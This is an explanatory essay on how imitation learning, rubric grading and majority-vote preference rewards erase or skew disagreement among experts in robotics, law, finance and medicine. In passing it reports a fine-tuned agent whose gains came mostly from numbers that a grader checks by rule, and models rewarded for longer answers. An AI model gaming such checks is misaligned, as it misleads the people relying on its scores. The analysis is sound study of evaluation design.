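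0.6(x + 1)² + 0.4(x − 1)²

The slope of this expression is 2x + 0.4, so the minimum is at x = −0.2, the average of the experts' choices. The error there is 0.96, compared with 1.6 for always steering left, as most of the experts did. The model therefore gets its best training score by driving almost straight at the obstacle. If the developer used absolute error instead, the minimum would be at −1, and the model would follow the majority.

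In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. A model trained to predict a single path averaged the routes and failed every time on all four tasks.

Averaging sometimes works. The mean of the 29 soccer estimates is about 1.39, which is reasonable, though two outliers make it a little high. But a linear regression and a Bayesian clustering model can't be averaged, and a report that mixed them would make no sense.

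A model that chooses between labelled options, such as "left" and "right", avoids the problem. As with plans A and B, likelihood training can keep the 60/40 split if the developer samples from the probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable option.

### Models that keep several routes

*Behavior Transformers*, by Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), applied this idea to robots. The method clusters the experts' actions and trains a model to give each cluster a probability. At each step the model picks a cluster at random according to those probabilities, then adds a small learned correction to get a precise action. The robot can turn left on one run and right on the next, with little risk of an action halfway between.

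In a driving simulator, half the demonstrations turned left and half turned right. The new model turned left 34% of the time and right 64%, so it learned both routes but not the even split between them. An ordinary squared-error model turned right 98% of the time and never turned left. It didn't average the routes, perhaps because a slight initial drift to the right took it to places that only right-turning drivers had visited. Both models reached the goal in 98% of runs, so the success rate alone doesn't show that the squared-error model lost one of the experts' two routes.

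On a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to push two blocks into two squares, in either order. The new model placed both blocks in 71% of runs, while none of the six alternatives ever did. Its choices were also split almost evenly, as they were in the demonstrations.

However, the training method shifts the model's probabilities away from the experts' shares. Shafiullah and colleagues used focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty, −log p, by (1 − p) to a power γ, giving more relative weight to options the model rates as unlikely. At γ = 2, a common setting, the loss for a 60/40 split among experts is lowest when the model predicts about 54/46. This favours the minority, which may help the model keep producing rare routes, but a developer who wants the true shares should use the usual penalty alone.

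Newer methods draw the whole action from a random process, without fixed clusters. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a movement. For the car, it should turn 60% of possible noise values into a left turn and the rest into a right turn. Somewhere between the two groups, a tiny change in the noise has to switch the car from one side of the obstacle to the other. Datres and colleagues prove that when there are many well-separated routes, either the conversion from noise to movement has very sharp transitions or some noise values lead to movements between the routes.

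Both patterns also appeared with a related method called flow matching. On the tasks with two and four routes, the model made sharp transitions between routes and succeeded in 100% and 99% of trials, respectively. On the two tasks with sixteen routes, the model learned nearly all the routes but often ended up between them. The transitions were gentler, invalid movements filled about half the space between routes, and success fell to 47% and 41%.

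Another family of methods gives the model a hidden code. During training, a second network compresses the expert's action into the code, which identifies the route the model should reproduce. In use there is no expert action to compress, so the developer draws a code at random. To make random codes work, training penalises codes that contain too much information about the action. If this penalty is too strong, the code no longer identifies the route and the model averages the routes again. Datres and colleagues show that identifying one of K equally common routes without error takes log K units of information, and that the information a code can carry shrinks in proportion to the penalty. They calculate that the default penalty in ACT, a widely used robot policy, is likely to leave only one route.

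### Do the standard tests contain real choices?

The robotics evidence for these methods is weaker than it looks, because demonstrations in many of the standard tests rarely take different routes. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct courses of action the demonstrations contained in similar situations. The average was between 1.0 and 1.2 on five common simulated benchmarks, and models that predict a single action stayed competitive. They cite other researchers who attribute the advantage of flow-based policies on such benchmarks mainly to noise added in training and to step-by-step computation.

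One of the five, a simulated kitchen, is also among the tasks on which Shafiullah and colleagues reported varied behaviour. The two findings are compatible because Shafiullah and colleagues looked at the order in which people did chores over a whole session, while Datres and colleagues looked at short stretches of movement. Someone who has started to open the microwave has few sensible options until the door is open. People make real choices at only a handful of moments, so an average over all moments hides them.

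Datres and colleagues also trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in a task with two valid approaches. The single-prediction model averaged the two and never succeeded. One of the hidden-code models learned only one approach but still succeeded 85% of the time, so learning one good approach can be enough to complete a task.

The argument for keeping the others is that circumstances change. Datres and colleagues point out that a robot that has learned only one way to reach a target has no alternative when an obstacle or a joint limit blocks it. Similarly, a model that has learned only the operation has no alternative when a patient can't have surgery.

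### Telling the model whose work it is imitating

A more direct remedy is to attach the expert's identity to each demonstration. The model then learns what each driver does in a given situation, and if each driver is consistent, it has no conflicting actions to average. The squared-error model outputs −1 when given the label of a driver who goes left and +1 when given the label of one who goes right. The developer can reproduce the profession's split by drawing a label at random for each run. There is a small precedent in the work with neurologists who classified muscle recordings, where a separate model for each neurologist predicted that person's labels well.

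The label helps only as much as it predicts the route. If every driver steers left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, the label doesn't help predict the direction, and the squared-error model again predicts −0.2 for everyone. If analysts do have steady habits, a model conditioned on one of them would copy a habitual formula error along with a considered view about risk. Each expert also supplies only a fraction of the data. The 65 companies with several valuations have at most three analysts each, and if all of an analyst's examples are manufacturers, they don't show how that analyst would value a bank.

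Labeling a demonstration with its goal or method can sometimes work better than labeling it with the expert's name. A research report could carry the tag "adjusts for position" or "compares raw rates", and a user could then ask for either. Shafiullah and colleagues note that stating the goal doesn't always remove the ambiguity, because people with the same goal still pursue it in different ways.

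### Splices in written analyses

A language model samples from the probabilities of separate tokens, so it doesn't need the clustering step and won't write the average of "left" and "right". But it does this at every token, so a long analysis gives it many chances to switch from one expert's route to another's.

Suppose two analysts value the same company, which should generate 1 million dollars in cash next year. A standard shortcut is to divide next year's cash by the discount rate minus the long-run growth rate. The first analyst thinks the company is risky but growing, and uses a 10% discount rate and 4% growth. The second thinks it is safe but slow-growing, and uses 8% and 2%. Both divide by 6% and get about 16.7 million dollars.

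A model that has learned from both analysts might combine the second one's discount rate with the first one's growth rate, divide by 4% and get 25 million dollars. The opposite mixture gives 12.5 million. Every input to these spliced valuations came from an expert, but neither expert would accept the result. If the model chose the two rates independently, with even odds, half its valuations would be splices. Averaging the experts' rates, which failed in the steering example, does no harm here, because 9% and 3% also give 16.7 million.

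In principle, likelihood training prevents this, because the model conditions on what it has already written and no demonstration pairs 8% with 4%. But it has to learn that the rates belong together, and the first may appear many pages before the second. Shafiullah and colleagues saw a similar failure in robots. Some of their comparison models kept switching between routes, and their own model did worse without its record of recent observations. Its success in the driving simulator fell by about a third. Those models had far less context than a current language model, so the result shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is in text.

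Grading by ranges can also miss splices. A discount rate of 8% and a growth rate of 4% may each be ordinary for the industry, so separate checks would pass both. GAUGE partly guards against this by also checking the ratio of the company's value to its earnings, which must be within 20% of the ratio in the original spreadsheet for full marks. The 25-million valuation is 50% too high and would earn nothing on that criterion. For research reports, an equivalent check would be whether the conclusion answers the question the chosen method can answer.

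### One demonstration per prompt

One demonstration per prompt gives a model no direct evidence that experts disagree about that case, but the model may still learn this from similar cases. For example, if a thousand companies are each valued by one analyst drawn at random from a profession that splits 60/40 between two methods, about 600 demonstrations will use one method and 400 the other. If nothing in the prompt reveals which analyst wrote the answer, the model's best prediction for a new company is a 60% chance of the first method and a 40% chance of the second.

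This works only if the model learns the general pattern. If it trains on the same thousand examples many times, it can memorise which method goes with which company. It may then give a confident answer about a new company based on an accidental resemblance to one in the training data. The split also disappears if the developer hires only one analyst or tells all its analysts to follow a house style.

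Ordinary training statistics would barely show this loss of variety because, as in the simulated kitchen, the disagreement is confined to a few places and the statistics average over all of them. Suppose an analysis runs to 2,000 tokens and a single token determines the choice of method. If the model's probabilities for the two methods move from the correct 60/40 to 99/1, the average loss at that token rises by about 1.2. Over the whole text, the increase is 0.0006 per token, which a developer would struggle to notice.

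If the model always picks the most probable token, differences in wording can distort the split between experts. Suppose the six experts who favour plan A begin their reports with three different words, two experts using each, while the four who favour plan B all begin with the same word. Plan B's opening word then has a probability of 40%, and each of plan A's has 20%. If the rest of the report follows from the first word, the model recommends the minority's plan every time.

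### Does fine-tuning narrow the answers?

The 2026 evidence is mixed, and the differences seem to come mostly from the training data. One-sided demonstrations narrowed the models that Dierking and colleagues trained, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can also restore variety. So imitation doesn't have to narrow a model, but it will if the examples are narrow. Later training on reward scores can narrow the answers further.

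Selecting demonstrations by score adds another risk. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on 146 agent-generated attempts at the training tasks that had passed a quality filter. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its score for assumptions fell by 4.9, and its total score hardly changed. Most of the gain was on quantities that GAUGE checks with numerical rules. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned the range that professionals' numbers fall in, but not the judgment behind them.

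A filter that accepts a range of values at least lets different answers through. But if a developer kept only attempts within half a percentage point of one analyst's discount rate, the filter would also reject most other professionals' work, since only 13% of comparisons between analysts show rates that close. A model trained on the remaining attempts would learn that one analyst's rates, and every training example would have a high score.

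The agents in the study already favoured round numbers. Forty percent of their discount rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in a sample of professional spreadsheets. Their rankings of companies by risk matched the professionals' rankings about as closely as the professionals' matched one another, so the agents weren't ignoring the differences between companies. Rounding removes some variety, but these figures don't show whether the agents rounded because of fine-tuning, earlier training or the short time they had.

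The companies with several valuations would allow a more direct test. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on a single spreadsheet per company and another on all of them, then have each copy value each new company many times. Two professionals typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points in the discount rate for the same company. If the first copy's answers vary much less than that but the second copy's don't, the missing demonstrations are the cause. If both copies vary too little, the cause is elsewhere in training or in how the developer samples answers. With only 137 spreadsheets, the result would be rough, and the developer would also have to check that the extra variety came from coherent valuations rather than splices.

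## Rubrics in law, finance and medicine: one author's weights and committee decisions

A demonstration shows a model only the approach its author took, but a rubric's author can award points for several. GAUGE did this with ranges taken from many professionals. Many rubrics for professional work, however, begin as one person's list, weighted by how much that person thinks each item matters.

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest public collection of rubrics for law and finance. The company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all held law degrees. The finance contributors had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience.

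### How a lawyer turns a strategy into points

The professional first writes a question that colleagues or clients would care about, then lists 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer. Each criterion must concern one thing and be either true or false of an answer. It must also be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. Together the criteria should cover everything a perfect answer would contain.

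A rubric's author picks one of six severity levels for each criterion, then chooses a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Critically important criteria, without which an answer fails, get 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7, and slightly important ones 1 to 3. Faults have matching negative levels, and errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical get −8 to −10. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing the level first makes the weights less noisy. It probably does, but two lawyers can still choose different levels.

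One published example is a question about the best pretrial strategy for a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer and now faces a felony wiretapping charge. The rubric's author wants to get the indictment dismissed. An answer earns 10 points for recommending dismissal under the First Amendment, 9 for arguing that the indictment fails if it doesn't allege a knowing state of mind, and 8 for predicting that the charge will likely be dismissed. Suggesting that the lawyer take the arguments to the prosecutor before filing earns only 3. Mentioning other pretrial motions or defences, such as suppression of evidence, is classed as critically detrimental and loses at least 8 points. A defence lawyer who preferred to negotiate first, or who was less sure of a dismissal, would presumably have written a different rubric.

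PRBench has a category of criteria for handling uncertainty. In law, it rewards an answer for stating assumptions, asking for missing facts, or showing how the law applies to different sets of facts. The category doesn't cover cases where lawyers agree on the facts but would choose different strategies.

Rubric authors can leave room for disagreement. A finance professional who wrote about keeping a bank liquid in a crisis gave 7 points for naming at least two of six payment-timing tactics, so two treasurers who preferred different tactics could both earn the points. But the same author gave another 7 points for using emergency borrowing in one particular order.

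### What 93.9% agreement on validity shows

A second expert reviews and edits each rubric and sends feedback to its author. At the end of data collection, an independent expert marks "agree" or "disagree" on whether each criterion is well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gives a short reason. These experts marked "agree" 93.9% of the time.

The 93.9% figure is decent evidence that the criteria contain few plain mistakes. It doesn't test the weights, because a lawyer who would give negotiation 9 points and dismissal 3 could still agree that both criteria are accurate and relevant. It doesn't test for omissions either, because the expert judges only the criteria already on the list. The earlier reviewer may have caught some missing criteria and odd weights.

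Even for what it measures, the figure implies that a second expert would dispute at least one criterion in most rubrics. The median legal rubric has 17 criteria, so if objections fall at random, the chance that a second expert accepts all of them is 0.939¹⁷, or about 34%.

Approving someone else's list is also easier than producing the same content unprompted. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. On average, an answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. This shows how far a list can go beyond what a colleague would write, but not that physicians rejected the other criteria, since a busy doctor leaves out plenty that they would accept if asked. A stricter check on PRBench would have two lawyers separately write rubrics for the same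 question, then compare their criteria and weights.

### How the weights change the better answer

As in Gunjal and colleagues' method, a language model does the marking. PRBench's formula is:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Faults count only in the numerator, so an answer with serious errors can score below zero. A model's overall score is its average over all questions, or zero if the average is negative.

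Suppose a supplier has failed to deliver, and the client asks two commercial lawyers what to do. Both lawyers agree that the advice should recover the client's full loss and keep the supplier willing to do business. The first lawyer weights these criteria 8 and 2, and the second weights them 2 and 8. Answer A recommends suing and meets only the first criterion. Answer B recommends a friendly settlement and meets only the second. Under the first lawyer's weights, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. Under the second lawyer's, the scores are reversed. A reviewer who checked only whether the criteria were valid would approve both rubrics.

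Averaging the lawyers' weights gives 5 and 5, so the answers tie at 0.5 even though each lawyer clearly preferred one. Any small criterion that separates the answers, such as a tidy layout, then determines which one wins.

Averaging can also favour an answer that neither lawyer would choose. Suppose both lawyers add a third criterion, that the dispute should end within a month, and give it 6 points. Answer C recommends taking a small payment now and dropping the supplier, so it meets only the new criterion.

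| Answer | First lawyer (8, 2, 6) | Second lawyer (2, 8, 6) | Averaged weights (5, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sue for the full loss | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| B: settle and keep the supplier | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| C: take a small payment and leave | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Answer C wins, although both lawyers rank it second. A client might accept it as a compromise, but no lawyer recommended it.

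Averaging also gives more influence to whoever uses bigger numbers. If the second lawyer in the two-criterion example had written 1 and 4 instead of 2 and 8, the ratio would be the same, but the averages would be 4.5 and 3, and A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. Scaling each lawyer's weights to the same total before averaging restores the tie.

Dropping the weights doesn't avoid the problem. Zheng and colleagues count all 30 criteria equally, so an author who writes four criteria about side effects and one about cure has in effect given side effects four times the weight. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

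To set the weights, Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders. Each win counts as a fixed ratio between the two criteria's weights. The final weights come from the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons, which gives larger weights to criteria that win more. Yang and colleagues report that, on six benchmarks, the resulting scores match human preferences better than equally weighted scores do.

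The method also looks for contradictions, such as recovery beating relationship, relationship beating speed, and speed beating recovery. If there are too many, the model goes over the comparisons again. That makes sense for a single judge. But three lawyers can produce the same circle by majority vote, even if each has a perfectly consistent ranking:

- recovery, relationship, speed
- relationship, speed, recovery
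- speed, recovery, relationship

If a developer applied the method to their combined votes, the revision would treat a real three-way disagreement as confusion.

### What committees do to minority views

Asking more people can correct for one author's quirks. What happens to a minority view then depends on how the group makes decisions.

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists what a doctor should ask during a consultation. Language models draft the criteria, and three experts independently vote to keep or delete each one, with two votes needed to keep it. If 40% of the experts in a specialty would keep a criterion, three chosen at random would keep it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. With 20% support, the probability falls to about 10%.

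A single author is more likely than the panel to include a minority criterion. If 20% of specialists consider a question essential, a randomly chosen author includes it 20% of the time, twice as often as the panel does. Across a thousand cases by many different authors, minority criteria would appear about as often as experts hold them, just as single demonstrations from many analysts can together reflect the profession's split. Each individual rubric would still be one-sided.

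A panel that votes on criteria one at a time can produce a list that none of its members wants. Suppose the draft rubric includes questions about family history, alcohol and sleep. Each of three experts thinks two of the questions are enough, but each would drop a different one. Every question gets two votes and stays in, so a doctor must ask all three to get full marks.

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) have a second clinician check whether the criteria are clinically defensible, whether the weights are right, and whether anything is missing. These checks cover both gaps in PRBench's validity figure. Unusual criteria are more likely to survive this kind of review, because a reviewer can find a criterion defensible without agreeing with it. The review should remove only views that the reviewer thinks no competent clinician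 could hold. Minority weights are more likely to be lost, since correcting them may just mean moving them toward the reviewer's own priorities. Ismail and colleagues say that the review turns one expert's opinion into specialty consensus, which is a strong claim for a process involving two people. Their study is also a pilot with only five cases.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) relied on documents as well as votes. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three clinicians checked the evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. Every criterion that made a medical claim had to link to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. The reviewers checked that the passage applied to the patient in question, and the criterion could not claim more certainty than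 its source.

Under this rule, a minority view can survive if a guideline supports it, but a view based on clinical experience can't, even if most doctors share it. The documents were mostly Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an answer based on equivalent international guidance might get no credit. When guidelines conflict and the evidence remains ambiguous, the independent experts decide, and they can remove a well-documented position.

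### Panels of language models

Gong and colleagues also use models as committees at two points, the first before the human vote. One model drafts sets of criteria, another scores them, and a third checks that a database of medical guidelines supports them. Sets that fail go back for revision. The three experts therefore vote on sets that models have already selected. They can suggest changes to the wording and scope, but they have no obvious way to vote on a question that the models never proposed.

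The second model committee, made up of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, marks the consultations. Each model judges whether a doctor model met a criterion, and Gong and colleagues compared three ways of combining the verdicts. The liberal rule requires one vote to pass, the majority rule two and the unanimous rule three. The choice of rule matters most for borderline answers. If each judge independently passes an answer half the time, it passes 87.5% of the time under the liberal rule, 50% under the majority rule and 12.5% under the unanimous rule.

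In a comparison with clinical experts on 300 cases, the unanimous rule generally did worst and the liberal rule best. Gong and colleagues still chose the majority rule for their main results, to limit undeserved passes. They describe these panels as simulating clinical decision boards, but the three models lack the separate professional experience of board members. The models learned from overlapping text and may make the same mistakes, in which case a vote adds little. A two-to-one split between them is also weak evidence that physicians would split.

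### How far people agree when the rubric is fixed

Once the criteria are final, experts can still disagree about whether an answer meets them. In PRBench, two experts marked the same answers from two models on 101 tasks. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.589, which is well above the roughly 0.36 for HealthBench but far from full agreement.

Zheng and colleagues compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. One group of 90, mostly residents, and another of 45, mostly attending physicians, marked the same answers against the same criteria. The measure, macro-F1, averages agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The mean was 0.772, with a range of 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. The groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, so chance agreement is close to one half, and a macro-F1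 of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.54.

The physicians disagreed most about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or how to follow up. One physician may give credit for what the answer implies while another wants it written down, so they mark it differently even though they may well agree about the medicine.

At the other extreme is Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which tests agents on work with drawings, charts, scans and spreadsheets. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark one answer to each of 50 tasks, and the experts agreed 99.8% of the time. The criteria explicitly state the expected value, tolerance or property. To concentrate on substantive factual, quantitative and structural requirements, the researchers also excluded criteria weighted 1 or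 2 out of 5 from this study, though these make up nearly 48% of the full benchmark.

### Was judgment excluded?

This is largely true of MKA. That isn't a flaw when the task is to read a length off a blueprint, because there is a right answer. But the 99.8% figure doesn't show that experts would agree about the lower-weighted criteria the study left out, let alone about open questions of strategy.

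Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that agreement depends on the type of criterion. Three physicians marked the same answers to 159 cases based on laboratory reports. Their average macro-F1 was 0.962 for calculations, 0.809 for recommendations and 0.801 for applying evidence to the patient. Individual physicians' kappas for applying evidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, compared with an average of 0.81 over all criteria. A benchmark could therefore raise its agreement by including more calculation criteria.

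Grading can also require no judgment because the rubric's author has already exercised it. Two lawyers who would never seek dismissal of the New Hampshire indictment can still agree that an answer recommends it. PRBench's rule that most readers should agree on whether an answer meets a criterion encourages this sort of criterion. The lawyers' agreement would show only that the criterion is clear.

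Vague wording can also lower agreement among graders, so low agreement doesn't show that a rubric respects different views. To separate these cases, a developer could ask each grader whether the answer meets a criterion and whether they would have included that criterion at its assigned weight. High agreement on the first question and low agreement on the second would indicate a clear rubric for a contested case.

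### Rubric scores as training rewards

When developers train on rubric scores, as Gunjal and colleagues did, the rubric author's weights affect what the model learns to recommend. In the two-criterion supplier case, six of ten lawyers weight the criteria 8 and 2, and four weight them 2 and 8. The average weights are 5.6 and 4.4, so suing scores 0.56 and settling 0.44. As with plans A and B, training at its optimum multiplies the starting odds, here by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and β is the strength of the pull toward the starting model. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.12 turns even odds into a 77% chance of recommending suing. At β = 0.01, the chance is over 99.99%. If the developer had hired only one of the six, the gap would be 0.6, and the model would recommend suing 99.8% of the time even at β = 0.1.

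The reward also depends on which model judges the answers, and competent judges differed in the 2026 results. Zheng and colleagues' main judge, GPT-5.1, marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked more than half as met. A judge that is equally strict with every answer does little harm in training, because training compares answers to the same question. But GPT-5.1 also ranked models differently from Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' marks. When each judge ranked 11 language models, they agreed on only two of the top three.

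The small judge matched the physicians' marks with an average macro-F1 of 0.826, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. It also matched them better than the two physician groups matched each other. This is possible because a judge trained on many physicians' marks can learn the usual verdict without reproducing individual physicians' occasional mistakes. For the same reason, it will tend to miss a physician's carefully considered minority view.

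Ismail and colleagues report closer agreement. Three models matched the clinicians' verdicts on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of 552 judgments. These are raw percentages. When at least two models disagreed with a clinician, the clinician reviewed the verdict. If the percentages were calculated from the verdicts after review, some of the agreement came from clinicians changing their minds.

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in testing. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a critical criterion 5% of the time. If a model writes sixteen answers that all fail the criterion, the chance that at least one gets undeserved credit is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and training then makes the model more likely to give that answer. With weights of 8 and 2, a single such mistake can raise an answer's score by 0.8, compared with 0.03 in an unweighted list of 30 criteria.

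Another risk is that models are rewarded for length. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter and longer answers, scores rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. Longer answers may contain more useful material, but when two strategies score almost the same, as they do under averaged weights, a model can gain more by writing a longer answer than by choosing the better strategy.

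### One accountable author or a committee

The main argument for a single author is coherence. The New Hampshire rubric describes one strategy, so a lawyer can see what they disagree with. A committee voting on each criterion separately might keep points both for dismissal and for a negotiation that makes dismissal less likely. A single author can also explain why a criterion got 9 points and correct it if the law changes, while no one person has to defend an average of several people's weights. Ismail et al. also make one person responsible, letting colleagues and models challenge a clinician's verdict on an answer but leaving the decision to the clinician.

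Each MKA task took an expert 3 to 8 hours, including writing the reference solution and the rubric, so a second independent author would roughly double the cost.

However, rubric authors make mistakes, and the PRBench reviewers rejected about one criterion in sixteen even after earlier checks. Developers may also unintentionally select for eccentric authors. Zheng and colleagues dropped cases on which models met more than half the criteria, and Ismail and colleagues kept only cases with an average score below 0.60. A low score can mean that the case is hard, or that the author wanted things few colleagues would ask for. On one obstetric case in the pilot, all three models missed 33 of the 38 critical criteria. It would be worth having a few other obstetricians answer the same question before treating such a result as a failure of the models.

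The author can avoid some of the conflict by giving points for reasoning instead of the final choice. The patient in the obstetric case has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Labetalol is a standard drug for the blood pressure, but it can narrow the airways. Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received it intravenously during their delivery stay. Their central criterion is that the answer should call asthma a relative contraindication, meaning a reason for caution and not a ban. A doctor could meet this criterion whether or not they would give the drug.

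For choices where this doesn't work, a developer could keep two complete rubrics and give each answer the higher of its two scores. In the three-criterion supplier case, suing and settling would both score 0.50, and the small payment that neither lawyer wanted would stay at 0.38. One bad rubric would be enough to reward a bad answer, so a second expert would first have to check that each rubric, including its weights, is defensible.

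## Professional work compared in pairs: what a majority verdict leaves out

A rubric's author has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. A judge who compares two pieces of work can apply the standards of their own job without writing them down. But the verdict records only which piece won.

OpenAI collected verdicts of this kind for GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, with a model's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the deliverables weren't labelled as human or model work. Graders may sometimes have guessed which one came from the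 model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two graders who looked at the same pair agreed 70.8% of the time. In this calculation, opposite choices count as zero agreement, and a tie against a preference counts as half. A grader who called every pair a tie would therefore agree with any colleague at least 50% of the time, so 70.8% is weaker agreement than it seems.

Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis lists the 71% agreement rate among GDPval's grading problems. Careless grading may well account for some of the disagreement. But Singh and colleagues found 99.8% agreement for MKA on the same measure, so what the experts had to judge probably explains much of the difference.

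The average also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Leaving ties aside, graders would agree 71% of the time if the profession split 82 to 18 on every pair, or if it were unanimous on 42% of pairs and evenly split on the other 58%. In the second case, more than half the verdicts would depend entirely on who did the grading.

### What a win rate keeps

GDPval's main result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The win rate averages individual verdicts, so a dissenting one still counts. If two of three graders prefer the model's work, the attempt counts as two-thirds of a win, whereas a majority label would count it as a full win.

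The win rate doesn't show which tasks the graders disagreed on. Suppose one model wins every vote on half its tasks and loses every vote on the rest, while another splits the graders evenly on every task. Both have a win rate of 50%. An employer could use the first model for the tasks it does well, but would need to know who will read the work before deciding whether to use the second.

A majority verdict also doesn't show why graders preferred one deliverable. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with 47.6% wins or ties, and was particularly good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that attractive formatting may win votes even when the content is no better. If one accountant prefers the clearer spreadsheet and another prefers the more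 accurate one, they may have different priorities, or the first may have missed a mistake. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications, which the researchers used to analyse why models lost, but the win rate doesn't include them.

A loss can also mean different things. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. In about 3% of ratings, the experts judged the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and in roughly another 26% they judged it unfit for use. The most common rating was that the work was usable but the human's was better. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model should have won.

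Later models have scored much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports wins or ties on 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting a tie as a full success. At the highest of these rates, graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each independently favoured the model 85% of the time at random, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs, which is more than the original agreement rate of 71%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports results on an internal second version with longer projects, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. A gain of that size could come from clear wins on a few more tasks or from slightly more votes on many contested ones.

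A pooled result and an individual expert's scores can differ in which side they favour. For *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten raters scored key steps in making complex molecules, some from a system called SynthEx and some from the chemical literature, on feasibility, strategic value, elegance and overall quality. On each of the four, at least one rater's scores favoured the side that lost in the pooled result. Agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.13 and 0.24), so the researchers calculated their uncertainty by resampling raters, to account for the possibility that a different ten might have reached a different result.

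### Turning votes into a reward

GDPval is a test, but developers can train on the same kind of verdict. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score, r, and predicts votes from the difference between two scores:

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer A, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

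Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula in different units. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted GDPval's tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, a 45-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 56% of comparisons. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a single AI model, rather than people, graded the first version of the adapted test.

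Let d be the reward model's score for the plan A answer minus its score for the plan B answer, and let p be the probability of preferring A that the formula gives for d. If the developer trains on all ten specialists' votes, the average loss has the same form as for ten demonstrations and is again lowest at p = 0.6. The odds of preferring A are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so d is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

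If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss is −log p. A larger gap always lowers the loss, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, so there is no best value. In practice, the end of training and the other examples limit the gap. But the label is the same whether the vote was six to four or unanimous.

The developer can avoid this without collecting ten votes on every pair. As with single demonstrations, the split is preserved if many similar pairs each get one vote from a randomly chosen specialist, and the best gap is still 0.405. With majority verdicts the gap is wider. Plan A is favoured by 64.8% of three-member panels, which corresponds to a gap of 0.61, and by 84.6% of twenty-five-member panels, which corresponds to a gap of 1.70. So a developer who pays for larger panels but keeps only their majority verdicts exaggerates the profession's preference for plan A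 even more.

Even if a reward model learns 0.405 exactly, it captures only the size of the split, not whether the specialists have settled views or are wavering. A vote also doesn't show whether a specialist thinks plan B is slightly worse or dangerous.

Giving each answer a single score causes another problem when majority preferences run in a circle, as they did for the three lawyers who ranked recovery, relationship and speed in different orders. If each priority has its own strategy, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three strategies have the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the lawyers split two to one on each.

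### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

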